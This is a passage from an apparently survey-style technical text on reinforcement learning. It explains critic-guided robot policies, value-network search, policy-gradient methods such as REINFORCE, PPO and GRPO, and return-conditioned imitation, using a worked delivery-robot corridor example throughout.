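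Zhou and colleagues compared a method that trains a flow policy with the critic against their own method, which uses the critic only when the robot acts. When they enlarged the networks from 0.8 million to 3.2 million parameters, the success rate of their method nearly quadrupled, while the policy trained with the critic did not improve. At 12.7 million parameters both methods overfitted, and the policy trained with the critic could no longer complete the task. The comparison covered five simulated tasks in one environment.

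A critic's gradient can also be wrong where its predicted values are right. Suppose the delivery robot has always driven along the centre line of the corridor. Let u be its speed and w its distance to the left of the line. Critics that predict u + 0.75w and u − 0.75w agree on every recorded trip, because w is always 0, but the first critic's gradient pushes the robot towards the left wall and the second's pushes it towards the right. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of functions in *RetraQ*. In a test with 16-dimensional actions, following the raw gradient produced actions with a predicted score of 1.50 and a true score of −16.8.

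### Reranking the samples of a fixed policy

When a robot already has a policy learned from human demonstrations, engineers can leave that policy unchanged and use a critic to choose among the actions it proposes. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) does this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step the policy samples several actions and the critic scores them. The program then picks the action with the highest score or samples one using softmax probabilities computed from the scores. Raising the softmax temperature reduces the critic's influence and keeps the choice closer to what the policy would do without it.

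The researchers had trained the critic on recorded demonstrations, marking the last three steps of each as successful. On six tasks with a physical arm, the critic raised average success from 24% to 44%. In one task, the original policy often dropped a mushroom before reaching the cloth it was meant to go on. With the critic, the gripper stayed closed for longer, and success on that task rose from 35% to 70%. The same critic helped much less with OpenVLA, a larger policy, whose average success in simulation rose from 24% to 27%.

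Reranking cannot produce an action that the policy never samples, but the critic can learn from failed attempts, which imitation has to discard. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, trained a critic on all their rollouts and used it to pick among the samples of a policy trained only on human data. Reranking and a method for collecting data where the policy had failed together improved final success on three physical tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over imitation alone. Reranking accounts for only part of that gain.

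### Guided Action Flow

A critic can also influence a flow policy while it is still forming an action, instead of reranking finished samples. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a physical robot in *Guided Action Flow*. Their policy was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters, which they trained on 40 human demonstrations of each task and then froze. It outputs chunks of 50 successive commands for seven joints and a gripper.

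The researchers then let the frozen policy attempt each task 40 times and trained a separate critic for each task on those rollouts, including the failures. The reward was 1 for the final chunk of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. Each critic has about 2.7 million parameters. It receives the joint positions, features from the camera images and a complete chunk, and predicts the return.

Training used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which computes its targets without evaluating the critic on actions that are missing from the data. A second network, V, learns a value somewhat above the average score of the recorded chunks. Its training weights errors by 0.7 when the critic's score is above V's prediction and by 0.3 when it is below. If two kinds of chunk are equally common in a state and score 0.4 and 0.8, V settles at 0.68 rather than at the average of 0.6. The critic's one-step TD target uses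 V for the later value, with a γ of 0.99 per chunk.

When the robot acts, the policy turns noise into a chunk in ten steps, and the critic intervenes at each one:

1. The policy outputs a velocity v, the direction in which it would change the current noisy chunk x.
2. The program uses the velocity to estimate the finished chunk, â = x − tv, where t falls from 1 to 0 over the ten steps.
3. It computes the critic's gradient g at this estimate and shortens g to a length of 1 if it is longer.
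4. It replaces the velocity with v − g/2 and takes the step. The sign is negative because this sampler runs backwards in time, so subtracting g moves the chunk towards higher predicted value.

The estimate in step 2 comes from Zhou and colleagues. A critic learns only from finished actions, so its gradient for an unfinished one is unreliable. In their one-dimensional example, using that gradient led to a poor action at every guidance strength they tried. Passing the gradient back through all the remaining steps was more accurate but very sensitive to small amounts of noise.

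Across six tabletop tasks, with 40 attempts per task for each method, guidance raised the success rate from 60.0% to 82.5%. The gains ranged from 15 percentage points for putting a bottle in a box to 35 for sorting parcels. When Yang and colleagues changed the lighting or added a distracting object in three of the tasks, guidance raised the success rate from 34.2% to 49.2%. The unguided policy succeeded in 58.3% of attempts at the same three tasks in normal conditions, so guidance reversed only part of the drop caused by the changes.

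A control experiment replaced each gradient with a random vector of the same length. On three tasks, this lowered success by 13.3 points compared with the unguided policy, while the critic's gradients raised it by 25. The critic also needed both camera features and joint positions as inputs. On two tasks, the full critic raised success by 20 points, whereas a critic without camera features lowered it by 21.3 and one without joint positions lowered it by 17.5, even though the policy still received both.

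The corrections were small. On the three tasks where the researchers measured them, the typical change to a chunk was 3% to 5% of the distance between two of the policy's own samples for the same situation. A slight change in where the gripper closes can determine whether a grasp holds, which may explain why the corrections had a large effect.

The critic distinguished successes from failures much better near the end of an attempt. In a separate set of 40 attempts at the bottle task, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 66% of the time in the first part of the attempt and 99.7% of the time in the last. Its early guidance is therefore based on weak predictions. The physical tests compared guidance with the unguided policy and with random directions, so they do not show whether reranking would have worked as well.

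Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. Steering with the gradient beat picking the best of four samples and used far less computation. Picking the best of 16 was slightly better than steering. Steering four samples and keeping the best one did as well as picking the best of 16.

### Keeping guided actions close to the data

In RetraQ, Liu and colleagues use the frozen policy to limit the damage from misleading gradients. A flow policy has learned to turn noisy actions into ones that resemble its training data. RetraQ moves a finished action along the critic's gradient, treats the result as slightly noisy and uses the policy to denoise it. Before moving the action, it also filters the gradient to weaken directions in which the recorded actions do not vary. In the 16-dimensional test, the denoising kept the predicted and true scores within 0.07 of each other.

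On a physical robot that had to plug in a phone charger, this raised the success rate from 55.0% to 76.7% over 60 attempts. Cleaning up the actions without using the critic gave 58.3%, so most of the gain depended on the critic. A second version of the critic gave 73.3%, but the improvement over the original policy was not quite statistically significant.

To train these critics, the researchers replayed the robot's movements up to a critical moment, altered the next action slightly and let the policy finish. They did this 270 times for each critic. Because the attempts started from the same point, differences in outcome showed the effect of the action. Ordinary rollouts show little of this effect because they try only one action per situation.

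The benefit of filtering the gradient is less certain. In one set of simulated tasks, the clean-up added 5.6 to 16.1 percentage points, and the filter added another 1.9 to 4.3, a gain within the variation between training runs. Zhou and colleagues got better results when they left out a similar derivative of the policy from their method.

### Search with a value network

If a program can work out what its actions will lead to, it can apply the value network to later positions as well as the current one. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, works this way. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, the expected result on a scale from −1 to +1. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

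1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in the tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus for moves it has tried less often.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and has the network judge it.
3. It adds this judgement to the average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
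4. It returns to the current position and starts again.

After several hundred repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often. The bonus for a move a is:

c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

P(s,a) is the probability the network assigns to the move, N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits to the position and the move, and c is a constant. The bonus makes the search try plausible moves first, and each move's bonus shrinks as the program tries that move more often.

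The value network makes this practical because the program can't play out every continuation of a game that may last a hundred more moves. Earlier Go programs estimated a position's value by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to compute the position after each move. MuZero, which followed in 2019, learned its own model for predicting rewards and future values, so DeepMind could also apply it to Atari games.

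Search can correct an error in the predicted value of the current position. Suppose the delivery robot has an accurate model of the building, but its network's value for the short corridor is too high, at 8.5. A one-step search that includes the risk of a fall gives the correct value of 8.0, so the robot takes the long corridor.

Now suppose the network predicts both corridors correctly at the junction but values the second bend of the long one at 7 instead of 10. A two-step search stops at that bend and values the long corridor at 0.9² × 7 = 5.67, so the robot takes the short one, which is a worse choice than it would have made without searching. A three-step search would have reached the door and given the correct value of 8.1.

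Search replaces predictions with actual outcomes as far as it reaches, and beyond that it depends on the network. Averaging over many positions reduces errors that vary from one position to the next, but it does not remove an error that the network makes for every position of a certain kind. Opponents have used an error of this kind to beat KataGo, a strong Go program built on the same principle. Like Q-learning, search also tends to select values that are too high.

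Physical robots rarely have an exact model to search with, but they can use a network that predicts the consequences of each candidate action instead. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites FOREWARN, which predicts future states this way and has a vision-language model evaluate them. If a prediction is wrong, the robot may choose a poor action even if the evaluation is sound.

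Search cannot correct the reward either, because it maximizes the same reward that trained the network. For example, if the beacon is beside the loading ramp, a deeper search only finds a faster route to the ramp.

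## Training a policy directly from outcomes

A policy network can learn which actions to take from the returns its actions earn, without comparing predicted values. Training raises the probability of an action in a given state if it turns out better than expected, and lowers it if the action turns out worse. Such methods are called policy gradient methods and include PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms developers commonly use on language models.

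### The REINFORCE update

Ronald Williams published the simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, in 1992. Its aim is to maximise the expected return J(θ), an average over every rollout τ that the policy might produce:

J(θ) = Σ_τ p(τ;θ) R(τ)

Here p(τ;θ) is the probability of the rollout and R(τ) is its return. Changing the weights θ changes only the probabilities, so the gradient is:

∇J = Σ_τ ∇p(τ;θ) R(τ) = Σ_τ p(τ;θ) ∇log p(τ;θ) R(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ;θ)]

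The second step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. It turns the sum back into an average, which training can estimate by running the policy and recording what happens. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ and drop out:

∇J = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ;θ)]

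Each term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ;θ) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. REINFORCE moves them in that direction by an amount proportional to the return. It needs no model of the environment, and the reward can be a 0 or 1 from a program that checks an answer. In practice, implementations usually multiply each term by only the sum of the rewards that follow the action, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

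At the delivery robot's junction, a single weight θ sets the probability of taking the short corridor, π(short) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If the policy picks each corridor half the time, ∇log π is +0.5 after a short trip and −0.5 after a long one. Each trip changes θ in proportion to its reward times ∇log π, which is 10 × 0.5 = 5 for a successful short trip, 0 for a fall, and 8.1 × (−0.5) = −4.05 for a long trip. These outcomes occur on 40%, 10% and 50% of trips, so the average update is proportional to −0.025, which correctly favours the long corridor.

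Noise in the updates is a problem. Almost every trip pushes the policy strongly towards whatever the robot has just done, and a fall leaves it unchanged. The standard deviation of a single update is 4.3, about 170 times the average update.

### Baselines and the advantage

Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return reduces this noise. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action taken there. Its contribution to the average update is zero:

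Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights.

With a baseline of 8.05, which is the junction's value under this policy, the three updates become +0.975 for a successful short trip, −4.025 for a fall and −0.025 for a long trip. The average is still −0.025, but the variance drops from 18.2 to 2.0. The robot therefore needs 3,200 trips, instead of about 29,000, before the typical error of the averaged update is as small as the true average.

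The usual baseline is V(s). The difference between the return and V(s) is then an estimate of the action's advantage, written A(s,a), and the gradient becomes:

∇J = E[Σₜ A(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ;θ)]

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting actions by their true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. In practice, training has to estimate the advantage. (Some robot policies use the estimate differently and take it as an input.)

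### What a policy network predicts

A policy network outputs the probabilities of actions, which need not predict outcomes. In the earlier softmax example, correct values for the two corridors led the robot to take the long one 52.5% of the time at temperature 1. A policy gradient method keeps raising that probability as long as the long corridor has a positive advantage, so with enough training it reaches 99%. That number reflects a preference between corridors, not a forecast that the trip will succeed or earn 8.1.

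Errors are harder to find in a policy's action preferences than in predicted values, which engineers can compare with the returns that follow. To check a 99% preference for one action, they have to measure how well the policy performs or try the alternatives. The training method does not require a policy network to estimate its chance of success, but the network may still compute something like it internally. Researchers have trained critics that read such estimates from a language model's hidden states.

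### Actor-critic training and generalised advantage estimation

Actor-critic methods train a value network, the critic, alongside the policy and use it to estimate advantages. In the methods below, the critic only determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of an action, so the finished controller can run without it.

The simplest estimate of an action's advantage is δₜ, the TD error that follows it (the reward plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current one). If the critic's values are correct, the average TD error after an action equals the action's advantage. If they are wrong, the estimate may be wrong on average too. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) therefore adds later TD errors with shrinking weights:

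Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The generalized advantage estimate equals the λ-weighted mixture of n-step returns described earlier, minus V(sₜ). Setting λ to 1 makes the policy update correct on average even with an inaccurate critic, but the estimate is noisier than with a smaller λ.

Suppose the critic's values are correct for the junction (8.05) and the second bend (10), but its value for the first bend is 8 instead of 9. The robot takes the long corridor, whose true advantage is +0.05. The TD errors are −0.85, +1 and 0, so the advantage estimate is −0.85 + 0.9λ. With λ = 0, the estimate is −0.85, and training moves the policy away from the better corridor. With λ = 0.95, it is +0.005, which has the right sign, and with λ = 1 it equals the true advantage of +0.05.

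Schulman and colleagues regard this kind of bias as more harmful than noise, because more samples reduce noise, but bias can make training settle on a poor policy no matter how much data there is. They still found that the best λ was well below 1. They used the method to train networks that turned joint measurements directly into motor torques, teaching simulated two-legged robots to run and to stand up from lying on the ground. The robots needed the equivalent of one or two weeks of real-time experience.

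### PPO's clipped update

The policy gradient is correct only for actions sampled from the current policy, so REINFORCE needs new rollouts after each update. Taking many steps on the same rollouts makes better use of the data but can change the policy so much that performance collapses.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several steps per batch and removes the incentive for large changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe this loop:

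1. Several copies of the controller act in parallel for a fixed number of steps with the current policy.
2. The program computes an advantage estimate for every recorded action, usually with a critic and GAE.
3. The optimiser goes over this batch several times in small portions. It adjusts the policy with the clipped objective below and trains the critic to predict returns.
4. The program collects a new batch with the updated policy.

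The objective compares each action's probability under the new policy with its probability when the controller took it:

ρₜ(θ) = π(aₜ|sₜ;θ) / π(aₜ|sₜ;θ_old)

L(θ) = E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2 and an action that originally had a probability of 50%, the range corresponds to probabilities from 40% to 60%. The objective then stops improving when the action's probability rises to 60% if its advantage is positive, or falls to 40% if its advantage is negative.

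Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms allows training to correct a policy that has moved the wrong way. Suppose an action has an advantage of −1, but updates for similar states have raised its probability from 50% to 75%, a ratio of 1.5. The clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −1.5. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still changes with the policy, so training continues to lower the probability. Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy moves, since updates for other states can push the ratio outside the clipping range.

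Schulman and colleagues tested seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because the score on one task fell far below the random policy's. Penalising the difference between the old and new policies averaged at most 0.74. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, but over the last 100 attempts another algorithm, ACER, had the highest in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO learned quickly and was much simpler to implement than ACER.

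### GRPO and the worked group

Early training of language models on human feedback relied mainly on PPO. The critic is expensive at this scale: according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the language model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, the grader scores them, and the group's average score serves as the baseline:

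Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, often with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

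Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If one of the eight answers is correct, it gets +2.65. If seven are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so in the original group each correct answer would get +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

In Dr. GRPO, the group mean used as a baseline includes the reward of the answer being scored. A baseline normally must not depend on the action, but here the dependence shrinks the average update without changing its direction. In a group of eight, an answer's own reward enters its advantage with a weight of 1 − 1/8, and the other seven rewards act as an ordinary baseline. The average update is therefore seven eighths of the true gradient.

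When all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the task from that group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore collects answers with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO also needs many answers per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group.

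### Why every token receives the same credit

Each action of a language model is a single token. GRPO uses one reward per answer and one baseline per prompt. It doesn't estimate how promising a partial answer is, so it assigns the same advantage to every token in the answer.

If a wrong answer contains nine sound steps and one arithmetic error, the tokens in all ten steps get −0.58. If a correct answer contains the same error and later corrects it, the tokens in the error get +1.73. Training still makes useful steps more probable on average over many answers, because they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

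A critic could assign different credit to different steps within one answer. Suppose it estimates the chance of success at 0.25 when the answer begins, 0.8 after a key step and 0.05 after a later slip. With no discounting, the one-step advantages are +0.55 for the key step and −0.75 for the slip. This helps only if the critic's estimates for unfinished answers are accurate.

Tokens with the same advantage can affect the weights by different amounts. The GRPO formula in *A Brief Overview* (2026) averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token answer.

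Researchers have tried different ways to recover finer credit for the parts of an answer. *Le Critique* (2026) brings back the critic and gives it information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution. *VIMPO* (2026) trains no separate critic. It estimates the value at the start of an answer from the group's rewards, sets the value at the end to zero, and trains the policy so that the values it implies in between fit the outcome.

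### PPO and GRPO compared

Choosing between a critic and a group average means trading bias against noise, so the better method may depend on how much data each update uses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size (the number of rollouts per update), how strongly PPO relied on its critic, and how long and complex the tasks were.

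The control tasks were Pendulum, in which a controller swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a simulated two-legged runner move forward. Attempts lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the controller received its whole reward at the end. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 short mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on long tasks at a computer's command line, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

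Both methods updated the policy with the same rule, which ignored actions whose probability had changed too much. "PPO" here therefore refers to estimating advantages with a critic and GAE, not to PPO's clipped objective. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of the critic, but it does not test the effect of clipping.

Reliance on the critic depends on λ, but a fixed λ means different things for short and long answers. At λ = 0.95, the full return has almost no weight at the start of a thousand-token answer. The researchers therefore adjusted λ to the length H of the rollout:

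λ(H) = 1 − 1/(αH)

In long answers, the full return then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage, regardless of length. Setting α to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 gives weights of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51. The table lists the average test scores in per cent for these settings, labelled heavy, moderate and light bootstrapping.

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
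|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Command line | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Command line | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
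| Command line | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Before this training, the models scored 20.0 on mathematics and 18.0 on command-line tasks. PPO scored higher than GRPO with small batches in both settings. On mathematics, GRPO scored higher than heavily bootstrapped PPO at 1,024 rollouts and matched the other two versions of PPO. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 512 rollouts, and the methods tied at 2,048.

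The control tasks followed the same pattern, and there the researchers could vary the length of attempts without changing the task. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 rollouts per update when attempts lasted 5 actions, at 256 when they lasted 25, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200. HalfCheetah was harder for GRPO at every length. With attempts of 200 actions, moderately and lightly bootstrapped PPO were still ahead at the largest batch. GRPO led or tied at the largest batch in 15 of the 18 control comparisons.

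Bootstrapping contributed little in the control tasks. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of lightly bootstrapped PPO at every batch size. Most of PPO's improvement over GRPO therefore came from using a separate baseline for each state.

### The direction of the update

Wei and colleagues explain these results by how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient. Two properties of a method determine this. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient, so a method with no directional bias has c = 1. Its noise scale ν is the variance of the update from one rollout divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine is approximately:

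c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 rollouts, the cosines are 0.64 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 rollouts, they are 0.90 and 0.95. The cosines are equal at about 3,700 rollouts. A larger batch reduces noise but cannot raise a method's cosine above its c, so heavily bootstrapped PPO falls behind first.

The researchers checked this formula in the control tasks, using about two million rollouts per checkpoint to estimate the true gradient. The formula's typical error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO between updates 500 and 5,000, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic usually reduced the noise.

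As attempts grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. Longer attempts spread one reward over more actions, so GRPO needs more attempts to identify which actions mattered. The researchers did not measure alignment and noise scale in this way during their language-model training, so the evidence for the explanation there is the similar pattern of scores.

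### What a critic costs

A critic can reduce computation when rollouts are scarce. On the command-line tasks, moderately bootstrapped PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. PPO's figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of preliminary critic training, which several runs shared. Even with all 50 hours added, PPO would use less than half as much computation as GRPO. At 2,048 rollouts per update, however, GRPO reached the same scores as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

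Better value predictions did not necessarily produce a better policy. The language-model critics received hidden information, such as the reference answer or the tests for the task. In mathematics, a critic given this information explained 97% of the variation in returns at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without it, but the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on validation problems. The two critics predicted returns about equally well near the start of an answer, which may partly explain why the difference between the policies was so small.

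The command-line results are the least certain because each comes from a single training run. The published error margins cover repeated tests of the finished model but not variation between runs. All runs within a setting had the same number of updates, so larger batches used more data in total. In mathematics, most methods' scores barely changed between 1,024 and 4,096 rollouts, so the ties there may partly reflect a limit on what a model of this size could learn in the time allowed.

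### The value-gradient hypothesis

GRPO works without a critic on answers thousands of tokens long, although reinforcement learning theory suggests that assigning credit over so many steps without one should be difficult. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose that critic-free training already carries a signal about value through backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through a network to calculate how each weight should change.

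The argument starts from an idealised rollout in which every state, action and reward is a smooth function of what came before, plus random noise that does not depend on the weights. Backpropagation from the return then computes how much a small change in each state would change the return. The average of this quantity is the value gradient, ∂V/∂s. It shows which changes to the state would raise the expected return, but does not give the expected return itself.

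The second step connects this ideal case with REINFORCE. If an action is the network's output plus noise of a fixed shape, the REINFORCE update equals the smooth update on average. Asadulaev and colleagues conclude that GRPO's update resembles a value gradient under these conditions.

A language model does not meet the conditions, because it picks separate tokens and backpropagation cannot pass through that choice. However, attention gives later positions direct access to the network's internal states at earlier ones, and backpropagation can follow that route. The researchers prove a limit on how much is lost at each token, which shrinks as the model puts more of its probability on a single next token. They argue that trained models put nearly all of it on one token most of the time.

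The limit on the loss is weakest when the model is uncertain about the next token, which is also when credit matters most. For example, it might be about to choose between two methods for solving a problem. When the model is almost sure of the next token, training has little to change.

The derivation also has a gap, because it treats the advantage as a constant and multiplies it by the reward, while GRPO's update contains only the advantage. If the advantage were constant, the average update would be zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average update. Letting the advantage vary with the action would fix this step, but the argument would then need a reward that changes smoothly with the action, which a grader that marks answers right or wrong does not provide.

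To test the hypothesis, Asadulaev and colleagues took 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, from different points in its original training. They predicted how much each checkpoint would gain from GRPO by multiplying the estimated strength of the value signal by the remaining room for improvement. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was about 0.60, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Adding each checkpoint's initial reward to the prediction gave a correlation of 0.73 with its final reward, but initial reward would help predict final reward under almost any theory.

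The task was to copy one of four labels from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave the correct label. The answer was a single token, so the experiment does not test credit assignment across a long answer, which is the part of the hypothesis that would explain GRPO's success. A more direct test would block the backward signal between positions during training on long answers and check whether GRPO got worse.

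The control experiments by Wei and colleagues are evidence against the idea that critic-free training depends on this signal. Their policies were small networks without attention that received only the current state, so backpropagation had no path from one action to an earlier one. GRPO still learned from a single reward after 200 actions, and on Pendulum it matched or beat every version of PPO once the batches were large enough. The REINFORCE derivation explains this without a hidden value signal, because the average update is correct and larger batches reduce the noise around it. Attention may still help language models assign credit.

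## Policies that are asked for a good outcome

Imitation can also use outcomes. Engineers label each recorded action with how well it turned out, then train a network by supervised learning to reproduce the action, given the state and the label. When the controller acts, the program supplies a good label, and the network outputs the kind of action that went with good labels in the data. This needs no search over actions and no policy gradient. The network also learns from failed attempts, which show which actions go with bad labels.

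Suppose a policy π₀ produced the data, and z is a label. With enough data, the network learns how often π₀ took each action on the occasions that received that label:

π(a|s,z) = π₀(a|s) p(z|s,a) / p(z|s)

Requesting z therefore makes an action more likely if z follows that action more often than it follows the policy's actions on average. The controller samples its actions directly from these probabilities, whereas GVC, described earlier, uses similar ones to calculate Q.

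### Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input to the network instead of something it predicts. The controller receives a command to collect a certain amount of reward in a certain amount of time. To create training examples, the program takes any two moments in a recorded attempt and treats what happened between them as a command the controller carried out. If the delivery robot took the long corridor and earned 10 within three steps, the network learns to choose that corridor when the command is "10 within three steps". Because each pair of moments gives an example, an attempt of 1,000 steps gives about half a million.

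When the controller acts, the command can set a target higher than the controller has ever achieved, such as twice its best total reward so far. The network then has to generalise from the commands it was trained on. Because the command includes time, the method does not need a discount factor.

Chen, Lu and colleagues popularized the approach in 2021 with the Decision Transformer, a transformer that reads a sequence of states, actions and returns and predicts the next action. The program sets a target return, carries out the predicted action, reduces the target by the reward received and repeats. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Emmons and colleagues later used a small, simple network to match its performance on most of a standard set of simulated walking tasks. The return label therefore seems to matter more than the transformer.

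Language-model developers often use a simpler version with only two labels, success and failure. They sample many answers, discard the failures and train the model to imitate the rest. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that one small training step on the successful answers moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1. Further steps on the same answers bring the network closer to a fixed target, the behaviour of the old policy when it succeeded.

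### Asking for a lucky outcome

Suppose again that the delivery robot has taken each corridor half the time. Only the short corridor ever produced a return of 10, so a network asked for 10 always takes it. The robot then falls on one trip in five and averages 8.0, although it would average 8.1 in the other corridor.

More data does not help, because the network has correctly learned which corridor goes with a return of 10 but cannot reproduce the luck of staying upright. Asking for a return of 8.1 would work here, but the designers would need to know in advance that 8.1 is the best achievable average.

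Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) give an example in *You Can't Count on Luck* in which even a modest request fails. One action always yields a reward of 1. Another yields 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain both actions equally often, a policy asked for a reward of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. They also proved that, with unlimited data, such a policy reliably achieves the outcome it is asked for only if that outcome is independent of chance events in the environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) and Yang and colleagues (2023) identified related limits.

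The problem had largely gone unnoticed on standard benchmarks, because Atari games and simulated walking tasks contain little randomness. Text generation has no randomness of this kind, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result. Outcomes can again depend on luck when a language model operates software or talks to people.

Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands in random environments. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, applies a similar idea to whole attempts. It trains a network to sort the attempts into groups that reflect how the controller behaved but don't help predict chance events. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return. In the corridor example, the groups would be the short and long trips, labelled 8.0 and 8.1. A robot asked for 8.1 would always take the long corridor.

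Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks where the best possible average is 1. It scored 1.00 on a gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, while a Decision Transformer scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. A strong method based on predicted values matched ESPER on gambling but scored 0.61 on Connect Four and 0.70 on 2048.

### Asking for better than average

Designers can request an action that did better than average instead of a particular return. At the junction, the average return is 8.05 when both corridors are chosen equally often. All the long trips (50% of the data) and the successful short trips (40%) exceed it. A network asked for "better than average" therefore takes the short corridor 44% of the time (40/90).

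This is an improvement on 50%, but luck still affects the label. The label compares a single trip's return with the average, so four out of five short trips count as better than average even though the short corridor's true advantage is −0.05. If the robot fell half the time, the short corridor would return only 5 on average, and the network would still choose it on a third of its visits.

The table shows what different labels do to a robot that starts by choosing evenly.

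| Label requested | Short corridor chosen | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 8.050 |
| Return of 10 | 100% | 8.000 |
| Return above 8.05 | 44% | 8.056 |
| "Success", assigned with probability return/10 | 49.7% | 8.0503 |
| Corridor's average return of 8.1 | 0% | 8.100 |

Russo analysed the "success" label in the fourth row, which marks a trip with a return of 8.1 as a success 81% of the time. Because the probability of success is proportional to the return, requesting success can never lower the average return if the network learns the probabilities exactly. The size of the gain depends on how much the available actions differ in value:

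expected advantage of the new policy / V(s) = (standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)²

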